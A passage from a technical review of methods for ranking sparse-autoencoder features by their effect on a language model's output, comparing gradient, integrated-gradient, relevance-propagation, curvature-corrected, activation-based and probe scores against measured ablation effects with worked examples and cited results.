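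| | Activation | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Measured fall without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 | 0.050 | 0.149 | 0.950 |
| Feature B | 2 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Feature C | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the features by gradient alone puts C first, although C is inactive and can't have contributed anything. This order is the reverse of the order by measured effect. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's activation correctly moves C to the bottom, but still leaves A below B, even though A has the larger measured effect.

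With a mean baseline, an inactive feature can get a non-zero score. If feature C had an average activation of 0.4, its score would be (0 − 0.4) × 0.5 = −0.2, because its absence made the output score lower than usual. This may be useful, but most readers of a ranking probably assume that every feature on it was active.

The formula that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use skips the SAE's encoder and measures a feature's presence by projecting the model's whole vector onto the feature's decoder direction. This projection can be large even when the SAE gives the feature an activation of zero, for instance because an active feature points in a similar direction. Using the SAE's activations avoids this problem and gives an estimate closer to the measured effect of ablating the feature.

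They also advise computing attributions on answers that the model itself wrote. If a person or another model wrote the text, the scores explain the probability the model would assign to that text, not why the model produced its own answer.

### A feature whose effect has leveled off

Feature A in the table contributes $1 - e^{-a}$ to the output, where $a$ is its activation. At $a = 3$, removing the feature lowers the output by 0.950. But the curve has flattened by then, with a slope of only $e^{-3} = 0.050$, so gradient times activation gives an estimate of $3e^{-3} = 0.149$. Feature B contributes 0.1 per unit of activation, so its estimate of 0.200 is exact. Gradient times activation therefore ranks B above A, even though removing A changes the output almost five times as much.

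The gradient only describes what happens close to the observed activation. A small reduction in feature A hardly matters, so extending the tangent to zero wrongly implies that removing the feature would hardly matter either. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn about the same failure on the plateau of a sigmoid, which also flattens.

Underestimating a feature's effect is worse for a search than overestimating it. Nanda suggests using gradients to list candidates and then checking the top ones by patching. Patching will rule out features that only looked important, but it will miss important features that ranked too low to be checked.

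For SAE features, the straight-line estimate seems accurate in most parts of a model. Marks and colleagues found it accurate in Pythia-70M except in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the effect. Nanda found it decent for small edits, such as replacing one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as replacing a whole residual-stream vector. Removing one feature usually changes only a small part of the vector, which helps the estimate's accuracy, but removing a strongly active feature can still be a large edit.

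### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients fix the leveling-off problem by measuring the slope at many points between the baseline and the observed activation. With a baseline of zero, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\int_0^1 g'\big(\alpha f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,d\alpha .$$

If only feature $i$ changes along this path, then by the fundamental theorem of calculus the integral equals $g(f_i(\mathbf{x})) - g(0)$, which is exactly the drop that zero ablation measures. For feature A, the integral is $\int_0^3 e^{-a}\,da = 0.950$.

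In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over a few points, and the estimate depends on where they are. Marks and colleagues use ten, starting at the baseline and stopping one step short of the observed activation. For feature A this would give 1.100, because these points give too much weight to the steepest part of the curve. Ten points that leave out the baseline and include the observed activation give 0.815. The midpoints of the ten intervals give 0.947 with the same amount of compute. All three choices restore the correct order of A and B.

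The larger difficulty is that giving each feature its own path takes ten forward and ten backward passes per feature, while ablating it takes one forward pass and has no error. So there's no reason to use separate paths for ranking, except to check a formula.

Marks and colleagues avoid this by sharing the passes among components that don't depend on one another, such as the features of one layer. The number of passes then grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model, but not with the number of features. Gemma 2 2B would need about 260 forward and backward passes for one dictionary per layer, which is feasible. However, features that share a pass change together, so a feature's score no longer measures the effect of removing that feature alone. Suppose two features both have activation 1 and the output is the product of their activations. Removing either one lowers the output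 by 1, but each gets a score of 0.5 when they share passes.

### Relevance propagation

Another approach keeps the single backward pass but changes the rules for computing it. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The score is still the change in activation times a coefficient, and the forward pass is unchanged. On the way back, RelP treats parts of the model's nonlinear operations as constants:

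| Operation | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size | Hold the divisor constant |
| Activation function, such as GELU or SiLU | Write the output as the input times a factor, and hold the factor constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Product of two signals, as in a gated feed-forward layer | Halve the gradient |

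Holding the activation function's factor constant gives an exact score in the example with feature A. The value $1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.950$ is 3 times a factor of about 0.317. Treating that factor as a constant slope gives a score of about 0.950.

RelP's estimate is less accurate when several features feed the same curve. If another feature adds 3 to the input of feature A's curve, the output is 0.998, and removing A lowers it only to 0.950, so the true effect is 0.047. The constant factor is now 0.998 / 6 = 0.166, so RelP would give each feature 0.499. That's a reasonable way to share the credit, but it is about ten times too high as an estimate of the effect of ablating one feature. The ordinary gradient gives 0.007, which is too low by a factor of six.

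Normalization shows a similar trade-off. Suppose two features produce the vector (3, 4), the model rescales it to length 1, and the output score is the first coordinate, 0.6. Removing the first feature lowers the score by 0.6, while removing the second raises it by 0.4 because the remaining vector, (3, 0), is rescaled to (1, 0). Gradient times activation gives 0.384 and −0.384. These two values always cancel here because scaling the whole vector up or down doesn't change the score. RelP holds the divisor constant and gives 0.6 and 0, so it gets the first feature's effect exactly right but misses the second's indirect effect.

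The halving rule corrects double counting. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example in which a signal of 3 enters a product twice, once multiplied by 4 and once by 5. The product is 12 × 15 = 180, so removing the signal reduces it by 180, but gradient times activation gives 360. Halving the gradient gives the correct value, and Edin and colleagues note that the rule can also be justified using Shapley values. But whether the rule helps for a given feature depends on whether that feature feeds both factors. If the signal had entered only through the first factor, the ordinary estimate would have been exactly 180 and halving it would give 90.

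Holding attention weights constant also has a drawback, because a feature whose only effect is to change where a later head attends would get a score of zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues saw smaller gains for attention outputs than for other parts of the model, and suggest that attention needs more careful rules.

The gains elsewhere were large. They compared RelP and ordinary attribution patching with measured patching on 100 pairs of two-name prompts, like the one about John and Mary, in eight models. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. But patching a whole layer's output is a much larger edit than patching a single SAE feature, so the straight-line estimate is more likely to be inaccurate.

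On SAE features, the comparison between RelP and integrated gradients is close. Both available studies built circuits from the highest-scoring features, set everything else to its average, and measured how much of the model's ability to match verbs with their subjects remained:

- In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found RelP about as good as integrated gradients with ten steps. It was somewhat better when they left out the error terms of the attention and feed-forward layers.
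- In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a slight improvement for SAEs trained on feed-forward outputs and none for SAEs trained on the residual stream. RelP helped more with ordinary neurons, where about 200 of them were enough to reproduce the behavior almost completely.

RelP needed one backward pass and integrated gradients needed ten, so RelP is the better choice if the two are equally accurate. But these tests score groups of features, and a circuit can work well even if its features are ranked in the wrong order. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about how well the methods rank single features.

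Edin and colleagues go further in the same direction with GIM, which keeps the gradients through attention but changes them to approximate the effect of disturbing several attention scores at once. When two positions carry the same information, disturbing either score alone does nothing, because attention shifts to the other position. GIM did very well on a benchmark for finding circuits. It should be worse at estimating single ablations, because it is designed to approximate joint changes, and the next set of experiments found that it is.

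### Correcting for curvature

A more direct repair is to add the next term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ for the change that an intervention makes to an activation. The error of the straight-line estimate is then

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\mathbf{H}\,\boldsymbol{\delta} + \Phi(\boldsymbol{\delta}),$$

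where the Hessian $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score and $\Phi$ is whatever remains. For zero ablation of an SAE feature, $\boldsymbol{\delta} = -f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$. The matrix would be far too large to store, but it isn't needed. One computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and differentiates again, which gives the Hessian-vector product $\mathbf{H}\boldsymbol{\delta}$ directly.

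For feature A, the second derivative at $a = 3$ is −0.050, so the correction adds ½ × 9 × 0.050 = 0.224 to the estimated fall. The new total of 0.373 is again above B's 0.200, but still well under half of the true 0.950.

Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, which compares the correction with the original estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\mathbf{H}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

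A value far below 1 suggests that the gradient is safe to use, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Feature A scores 0.224 / 0.149 = 1.5. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were off by that much.

The numerator of this score is the one-step correction, so computing the score already gives the correction. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which features to ablate, or to correct more thoroughly, than for deciding where to apply the one-step correction.

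The more thorough correction splits the path into $K$ equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the curvature at the start of each. Zhang and Wang prove a bound on the remaining error that shrinks as $1/K^2$. For feature A, going from five steps to ten raises the estimate from 0.902 to 0.937 and cuts the remaining error by a factor of almost four.

#### Results by model

Zhang and Wang tested five families of models, with the log-probability of the correct token as the output score. For the two-name prompts they swapped the names, and for factual prompts they replaced one token with a random one. They report the average error on the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects:

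| Model and prompts | Gradient | One-step correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
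| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

On the name prompts, using five steps removed most of the error in every model but Pythia-410M and was about as accurate as integrated gradients. In Pythia-410M, the edits were so large that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. GIM was significantly worse than the plain gradient on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them.

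The results on the factual prompts are harder to interpret. Integrated gradients were computed by changing one head at a time, so with enough steps they should match the measured effect exactly, yet their errors were 32% to 64%. Ten steps may be too few, although on Pythia-410M's name prompts 35 steps did no better than ten (18.5% error against 17.3%). Some of the remaining error probably has a cause other than curvature, so correcting for curvature would not remove it.

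The typical error across all components was much smaller than for the top five. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.1% to 1.1%. A real head in GPT-2 behaved much like feature A. Its measured effect was 0.765, the gradient estimate was 0.174 and the corrected estimate was 0.404. The correction moved the head from 27th place to 12th, while its true place was 7th. Across whole rankings, the correction made little difference, raising the rank correlation with measured effects by at most 0.015. With the plain gradient, that correlation was between 0.35 and 0.72 in the models tested.

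Gradient estimates are less accurate for larger edits, such as zero ablation. In Gemma 2 2B, the median error for heads was 7.4% when the replacement came from a prompt with one random token changed, but 18.3% when it was zero. The one-step correction reduced these errors to 0.8% and 3.8%.

#### The source of the curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the layers after the edited component rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated.

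Their results for neurons don't fit this well. In Pythia-410M, the gradient's median error was 35.2% for edits made just before a neuron's activation function and 4.3% for edits made just after it. The later layers are the same in both cases, so the difference must come mostly from the activation function. An SAE feature adds its decoder direction straight to the residual stream, so only the later layers matter for a single ablation.

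#### What the correction costs

In Pythia-410M, scoring all components of a prompt took 0.8 seconds with the plain gradient and 2.2 seconds with the one-step correction. For models with eight billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients with a separate path for each head.

Measuring the effects directly is a better alternative than that comparison suggests. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so integrated gradients with ten steps need 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Patching each head needs only 1,024 forward passes and has no estimation error. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, patching uses a thirtieth of the compute, or roughly 20 GPU-hours.

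Correcting or ablating each feature separately is impractical with hundreds of thousands of SAE features. Zhang and Wang describe computing one Hessian-vector product for all components together and then taking each component's share. This takes only two backward passes, but each share includes the curvature between that component and all the others. In the example where the output is the product of two activations of 1, the plain gradient correctly gives 1 for each feature. The joint correction lowers both to 0.5, as integrated gradients do on a shared path.

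For a large dictionary, the practical choice is to score every feature with gradient times activation or RelP, then ablate the highest-scoring ones to measure their effects exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also uses some of these measurements to adjust the estimates for the remaining features.

### Curvature from the SAE's encoder

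Zhang and Wang's experiments cover attention heads, neurons and whole-layer outputs, but include only a small test of SAE features, on two layers of GPT-2 small. They note that an SAE's encoder may add curvature. It adds none when one ablates a feature and runs the rest of the original model, because nothing passes through an encoder after the edit. The encoder's curvature matters for circuits, which trace how a feature in one layer changes the features in the next.

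In a TopK SAE, the gradient doesn't capture the jump in a feature's activation when it becomes one of the $k$ largest. Suppose the cutoff is 1.0, and an ablation upstream raises a feature's encoder value from 0.99 to 1.01. Its activation goes from 0 to 1.01, but the gradient predicts no change, because an inactive feature's activation stays at zero under small changes. The second derivative is also zero, so a Hessian correction would miss the jump too.

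These jumps are common. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed single features in five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models. This changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, and the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change. In a pair of SAEs that keep every positive value, and so have no jumps, such features accounted for only 5% of the change.

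To fix this, Li uses gradients to predict the change in every encoder value, including those of inactive features, and then picks the $k$ largest values again. In one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, this lowered the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

The corrected activations were better, but when Li decoded them back into the model, they predicted the change in its preference between singular and plural verbs less accurately than the uncorrected ones did. The features that switched on or off added up to a larger change than the model itself made. This switching is partly a product of the dictionary, so gradients through the model's own layers are a safer way to rank features by their effect on the output than gradients through the encoders of later SAEs.

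## Scores based on how strongly a feature is active

The simplest way to rank features is to sort them by activation. This takes no backward pass or extra run of the model, but the ranking doesn't depend on the output, so it stays the same for a given prompt no matter what we want to explain about it. In the example with John and Mary, switching from log-probability to logit difference reversed the order of two features. Sorting by activation would give the same order with either metric, even if the model had written "John".

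Researchers have refined this score in several ways. Some refinements bring the output in, but only by observing how it varies alongside the feature or by reading the SAE's weights:

| Score | Formula for feature $i$ | Uses the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ | No |
| Summed activation | $\sum_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$ over the tokens $t$ | No |
| Rarity-weighted activation | $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\log\frac{N}{1+n_i}$ | No |
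| Vocabulary score | $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_y$ for output token $y$ | Only which token it was |
| Probe coefficient | $\operatorname{cov}(f_i, Y)/\operatorname{var}(f_i)$ across prompts | Its value $Y$ on each prompt |

### Pooling and rarity weighting

Raw activations are comparable across features only if all decoder directions have the same length. If one feature's direction is twice as long as another's, it adds an equally large vector at half the activation. Guo and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by the length of the feature's decoder direction.

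For a text of many tokens, one can sum a feature's activations, average them or take the maximum. The sum and the average rank features in the same order on a single text, but the maximum can rank them differently. A feature with activation 1 at twelve tokens ranks above a feature with activation 8 at one token by the sum (12 to 8) but below it by the maximum (1 to 8). In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to search documents and found that the sum worked slightly better than the maximum, probably because it includes the evidence from repeated weak activations.

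Some features are strongly active on almost any text, just as "the" appears in almost any document. Search engines handle common words by multiplying each word's count by its inverse document frequency (IDF), which is large for rare words. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, applied the same idea to SAE features. They used

$$\text{idf}(i) = \log\frac{N}{1+n_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of passages in a collection and $n_i$ is the number in which feature $i$ is active. Their SAE takes apart the vectors of SimLM, a model that turns each passage into a single vector for search. One of their examples is a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s:

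| Feature's description | Activation | With IDF | Implied share of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and distinctions between concepts | 4.943 | 0 | about 100% |
| Financial and social benchmarks around 1960 | 0.903 | 5.801 | 0.16% |
| Fact-based encyclopedic prose | 0.555 | 0.981 | 17% |
| Culture and fashion of the 1960s and 70s | 0.296 | 1.583 | 0.5% |
| Income-related financial topics | 0.256 | 1.623 | 0.18% |

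The last column is calculated from the ratio of the two scores, assuming the logarithm is natural. The feature with the highest activation gives almost no information about the passage. Weighting by IDF moves it to the bottom and puts the three features about money and the 1960s at the top.

The weighted list is a better description. Park and colleagues gave such lists to six graduate students, who picked the right passage out of ten in 94.3% of 600 trials. They didn't repeat the test with unweighted lists, so the result doesn't measure how much IDF helped. When they searched with raw activations instead of their full weighting formula, the quality of the top ten results fell by 11% to 18%, but IDF is only one part of that formula.

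These scores are not evidence about what caused an output. IDF multiplies each feature's activation by a fixed number that doesn't depend on the output, and a feature that is active on every text can still be essential to an answer. Mean ablation also discounts common features, but only for their average activation. If a feature is always active but is three times as strong as usual on this prompt, it could have a large mean-ablation effect and still get an IDF score of zero.

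The weights also depend on whether one counts tokens or passages. A feature active on a random 1% of tokens would appear in 87% of 200-token passages. The formula matters too. Clavié and colleagues use a version from text search, $\log\frac{N-n_i+0.5}{n_i+0.5}$, which is negative for any feature active in more than half the documents. Negative weights would rank such features below inactive ones.

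### Comparing a feature with the output vocabulary

A model computes its logits by multiplying its final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column $\mathbf{u}_y$ for each token $y$. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's decoder direction by the same matrix, after the model's final normalization:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_i = \text{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)\,\mathbf{W}_U .$$

The calculation uses no input text. Its result has one entry per token in the model's vocabulary, and the largest entries show which tokens the feature would promote if nothing else happened between its layer and the output. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens include "trusted", "Trust" and "distrust".

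To explain a particular output, one could multiply the answer token's entry by the feature's activation. After the last layer, this product is nearly the same as gradient times activation for the answer's logit, because only the normalization and the unembedding remain. In earlier layers, the product omits the feature's effects through later layers. A feature that influences where a later attention head attends could therefore score near zero, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

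Liu and Deng measured what share of features have a coherent set of top tokens. By their thresholds, about a quarter do in the two smaller Gemma 2 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was near zero in the first layers and rose to more than half in the last. In the Gemma models, it was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle ones. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, so an early feature that merely recognizes a word may appear to promote it.

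For features that passed the test, the top token was a good guide to their effect. Liu and Deng took the prompt on which each feature was most active, set the feature to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of similar size without coherent top tokens. But this measures only the effect on each feature's top token, on the prompt that activated it most, while an evaluator ranking features for one output has to explain whichever token the model produced.

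### The score for choosing features to steer with

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* adds an experiment to the vocabulary score. Its authors call the result an "output score", which is confusing here because it isn't the number a ranking explains, so $S_{\text{out}}$ is a safer name. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise one feature by ten times the activation of the strongest feature on that prompt. They then look at the feature's 20 top vocabulary tokens and take the one the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

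$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}.$$

A companion input score $S_{\text{in}}$ uses only observed activations. It is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among its 20 top vocabulary tokens.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few features had both a high input score and a high $S_{\text{out}}$. Input scores were high in early layers, $S_{\text{out}}$ was high in late layers, and both were low in middle layers. One feature in layer 8 had variants of "primary" as its top tokens, an input score of 0.82 and an $S_{\text{out}}$ of almost zero. Turning it up strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 with "hair" as its top token had an input score of 0 and an $S_{\text{out}}$ of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write a coherent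 sentence about a girl's hair.

Filtering by $S_{\text{out}}$ improves steering, but by less than the reported gain of two to three times. That figure compares the filtered features with SAE scores published in an earlier benchmark, AxBench, and the unfiltered features in the new experiment already outperformed those scores. Keeping only features with an $S_{\text{out}}$ of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

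$S_{\text{out}}$ has the same weakness as other steering tests when used to explain an output. It would give the hair feature the same high score on a text where that feature is inactive.

### Correlations and probes

Many researchers choose features by how their activations vary with a behavior across prompts. They use the correlation between activation and output, the difference in average activation between two groups of prompts, or a probe (here, a linear regression of the output on the activation). A probe has the advantage of predicting that zero ablation will change the output by $-\beta f_i(\mathbf{x})$, where $\beta$ is the probe's coefficient.

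A probe can fit the data well and still wrongly predict the effect of changing a feature. Suppose two features always have equal activations and the output equals the activation of the second. A probe on the first feature fits perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, but changing that feature alone doesn't affect the output. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two activations would be equal in all of them. Ablating only the first feature would reveal it, because the activations would then differ.

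Guo and colleagues turn this into a proof. Take two prompts with activation vectors $\mathbf{x}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}_2$, and a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 at right angles to $\mathbf{x}_1 - \mathbf{x}_2$. For any number $t$, define an alternative model

$$F_t(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + t\,\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_1).$$

The added term is zero on both prompts, so $F_t$ and $F$ give the same outputs on them, and every correlation and probe coefficient is the same. But the effect of adding $\varepsilon\mathbf{v}$ to the activation differs between $F_t$ and $F$ by $\varepsilon t$. Since $t$ can be any number, the observations are consistent with an effect of any size and either sign.

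The same holds for more prompts whenever the average edit points outside the directions in which the prompts differ. Guo and colleagues compared at most eleven prompts at a time, which differ in at most ten directions, while the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries per token. More than 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside those directions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would weaken the argument. The argument also limits only what one can learn from activations and outputs alone. Anyone who can run the model can compute its gradients, which determine the slope in every direction.

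### Three sources of the gap

Given gradients, the probe's error splits exactly into three parts. Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the change an intervention makes to the activation vector on a given prompt, $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ its average over prompts, and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ the average gradient of the output score. The gradient estimate of the average effect is $\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\Delta}\cdot\nabla F]$, which Guo and colleagues call the attribution.

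Let $\rho$ be the change the probe predicts. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be how the whole vector typically shifts across prompts when the probe's input moves by as much as the edit moves it, and let $\boldsymbol{\beta}_*$ be the slope of a regression on the whole vector. Then

$$\rho - \alpha = \mathbf{w}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\beta}_* - \boldsymbol{\gamma}) + (\mathbf{w}-\bar{\mathbf{u}})\cdot\boldsymbol{\gamma} - \mathbb{E}\big[(\boldsymbol{\Delta}-\bar{\mathbf{u}})\cdot(\nabla F-\boldsymbol{\gamma})\big].$$

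Each part is a difference between two quantities, which invented examples make easier to see:

| Part | Difference between | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The slope from prompt to prompt and the average slope at each prompt | A feature contributes $1-e^{-a}$ and has activations 0 and 3 on two prompts: 0.317 against 0.525 |
| Omitted-variable term | The effect of everything that varies with the feature and the effect of what the edit changes | Two features always move together and only the other one matters: 1 against 0 |
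| Edit–gradient covariance | The average edit times the average slope and the average of their product | Zero ablation with activations 4 and 0, where the slopes are 0 and 1: −1 against 0 |

The covariance is zero for steering, because the edit is the same on every prompt. For ablation, it can be large relative to the effect, because a feature may be strongly active on prompts where the output doesn't depend on it.

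### Probes and gradients against measured effects

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks were:

- capitals, as open questions and as multiple choice
- the languages of countries
- people's birthplaces and people's occupations
- antonyms and the last letters of words
- patterns set by examples in the prompt, and sentences with two names
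- addition and subtraction

The features were chosen using 7,063 prompts and tested on 1,755 others. The output score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Each comparison included only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe across all of a task's prompts would mostly measure differences between answers.

Most of the features came from FDFI, a method that scores how important each feature is for predicting the output while allowing for correlations among features. Like a probe, it uses only observed activations and outputs. Guo and colleagues set each chosen feature to zero at every token but the first and compared the measured effect with the two predictions:

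| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with effect, gradient | Correlation with effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's rate of 17% to 35% is below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because it used only the last token of the prompt. It therefore predicted no change for any feature inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted such predictions as wrong. They also tried probes on activations averaged over the prompt, which nearly always predicted some change. These predictions had the opposite sign from the gradient estimate for about 16% of features in Llama and for 34% to 54% in the other models, so these probes were still poor guides. The gradient predicted signs much better in every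 model, but its correlations of about 0.6 in the Gemma models are low enough that a ranking based on it could contain many errors.

The probe also exaggerated effects. Among features chosen for their large coefficients, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step. For all 380 of these features, the gradient estimate had the correct sign and was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was.

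The earlier example with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" shows how such errors affect a ranking. FDFI selected 39 features and ranked first one that made a larger edit but barely affected "Turkish". The feature that had been suppressing "Turkish" ranked only 23rd. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 for the first feature and 0.224 for the second, in the study's standardized units, and the measured changes were 0.015 and 0.201. Sorting by the size of each feature's contribution to the vectors would have produced the same mistake as FDFI. This was the only example that met a selection rule favorable to gradients, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

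#### How far the gradient estimate reaches

A broader test covers 28 combinations of model and task. In each, Guo and colleagues steered with every feature that FDFI had selected and checked whether a score ranked first the feature with the largest response per unit of steering. Random choice would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28:

| Size of the steering step | Gradient | FDFI | Probe coefficient |
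|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| The feature's maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Twice the maximum | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

FDFI and the probe were no better than chance at any step size. The gradient was perfect for small steps but had lost most of its advantage when the step was five times the maximum activation. At that size, its estimate was off by more than half for 65% to 74% of the features, compared with 4% to 24% when the step equaled the maximum. The effects of heavy steering therefore need to be measured directly. The gradient is safer to use for zero ablation, because ablation only moves a feature from its current activation to zero at each token.

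#### An exception in Gemma 2 2B

Guo and colleagues also used each method to choose a set of up to ten features per task, then removed the whole set on held-out prompts. Removing the gradient-chosen sets had a larger average effect than removing those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. The effect was also larger than for sets chosen by differences in average activation in 24 combinations, and larger than for FDFI's sets in 23.

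In Gemma 2 2B, however, FDFI's sets had the larger average effect, about 0.72 standard deviations of the log-probability against 0.51. Across all four models, the gradient's lead over FDFI was 0.49, but the interval allowing for the choice of tasks ran from −0.18 to 1.44. Gradients are therefore not reliably better than FDFI for choosing sets, even though they predict the effects of single features much better. This may be because Guo and colleagues built the gradient sets by adding up single-feature estimates, which ignores interactions between features.

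### Firing frequency and importance

Weighting features by rarity would improve a causal ranking by accident if rare features tended to matter more. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared how often features are active with how important they are in 20 SAEs of four types. In three types the rank correlation was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10, so rarer features tended to be more important. In the fourth type, TopK, it was +0.74. Across all 20 SAEs it was 0.24, below the threshold of 0.70 they had set in advance.

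Sarkar and Deka estimated "importance" as the absolute value of gradient times activation, averaged over 200 prompts, without removing any features. In a separate check on Gemma 2 2B, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact patching but only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation. The last figure is not clearly different from zero. The study is therefore weak evidence about ablation effects.

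Because the scores are averaged over prompts, a rare feature, which scores zero on most of them, needs a large estimated effect when it is active to get a high average. The negative correlations therefore probably understate how much rare features matter on the prompts where they appear. In TopK SAEs, common features could have higher averages just because they are active more often. Rarity weighting might help a little with some dictionaries and hurt with others, so an evaluator would have to check it by ablation.

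### Good uses for activation scores

Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so zero ablation can skip every inactive feature. When a feature is active, the strength of its activation is a poor guide to its effect. In Noël's experiments, strength explained almost none of the differences in a feature's effect from token to token.

Activation scores are also good for finding texts. Clavié and colleagues treated 32,768 SAE features as the words of a search index, with 16 active per token. They trained the SAE only to reconstruct vectors, yet for both single-vector search models they tested, searching with its features worked better than the model's usual scoring. After finding an influential feature on one prompt, a researcher could use such an index to find other prompts where it's active and ablate it there too.

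Activations come closest to explaining an output when little computation follows them. A search model like SimLM scores a passage by multiplying its vector with the query's vector, so a feature active in both adds roughly the product of its two activations to the score. When Park and colleagues gave people the weighted features of a query and two passages, the people predicted which passage the model would rank higher in 90% to 94% of cases. The model may have failed on the query "which pathogen depends on living cells" because a wrong passage shared a feature about the immune system with the query, while the right passage had a feature about viruses needing host cells that the query lacked. In a language model, many layers of attention and feed-forward computation usually lie between a feature and the answer, and activations alone don't show what those layers do with the feature.

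## Experiments that compare the scores with measured effects

Only a few studies have compared rankings of SAE features with the measured effects of changing those features, and their results seem to conflict. Gradient scores predict the effects very well in some studies and barely at all in others. Much of the conflict arises because several studies computed the score for one quantity and measured the effect on another.

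### Removing the top features behind a correct answer

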